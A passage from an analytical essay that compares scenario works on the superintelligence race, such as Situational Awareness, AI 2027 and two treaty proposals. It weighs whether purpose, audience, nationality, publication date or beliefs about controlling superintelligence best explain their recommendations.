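These calculations also assume that the works are independent, but the same people wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and several teams advised one another. The 11 works therefore provide less information than 11 independent cases would. The reader who classified the works also knew who had written them, which could have biased the classifications.

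### Other explanations

Some of the differences depend on whether a scenario is meant to forecast or to recommend. Forecasts of a race are common whatever the author's background, and most proposals for cooperation appear in recommendations. Purpose doesn't explain all the differences, because *Situational Awareness* and MIRI's treaty both recommend policies to governments, and those policies are nearly opposite.

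The intended reader may explain why so many works focus on relative gains. RAND and CNAS write for American officials. Scher and colleagues address world leaders and accept that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". *AI 2040* also addresses American policymakers, according to the AI Futures Project, but it asks them to give up part of that lead. Works for an American audience are therefore more likely to use the language of national advantage, but they can still propose a treaty.

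Nationality seemed important in the European and Canadian works, which raise concerns about what an American winner would do to its allies. It is a less reliable predictor for individuals. Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany but makes the strongest case for American leadership. Scher and colleagues work at an American institute, yet they fear that one to ten people could control a superintelligence with little public oversight.

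Publication dates fit the leanings fairly well. *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027*, which all lean realist, appeared between June 2024 and April 2025, and the two treaties followed in November 2025 and July 2026. Authors may have become more interested in cooperation as AI improved and tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. They may also have turned to solutions because others had already described the problem. Frelinger and Mueller's defensive realism, which dates from 2026, is an exception to the trend.

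Beliefs about technology predict the recommendations best. Aschenbrenner expects humans to control superintelligence and recommends winning the race to build it. The two treaties were written by people who think control will be very difficult. Predd and colleagues found that the players in Two Moonshots divided along similar lines, although they had the same briefing. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the main exception, because Hendrycks and colleagues also fear a loss of control but rely on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. They doubt that anyone can verify compliance with one, and that doubt is partly a belief about technology.

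Background can still matter. Someone who spends years on AI safety may come to believe that superintelligence is hard to control, and so may favour a treaty. Background would then affect the recommendation through a belief about technology, without changing the author's theory of states. Researchers would miss this effect if they compared only authors with the same beliefs about technology, and would mistake it for a difference between realists and institutionalists if they ignored those beliefs.

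A better test would be to ask AI researchers and security analysts to continue the same scenario twice, once with a superintelligence its owner can control and once with one nobody can control. If governments behaved alike in both groups' versions whenever the technology was the same, the professions would differ mainly in what they expect of AI. If governments still raced more often in the security analysts' versions, the analysts' background would be linked to a view of how states behave.
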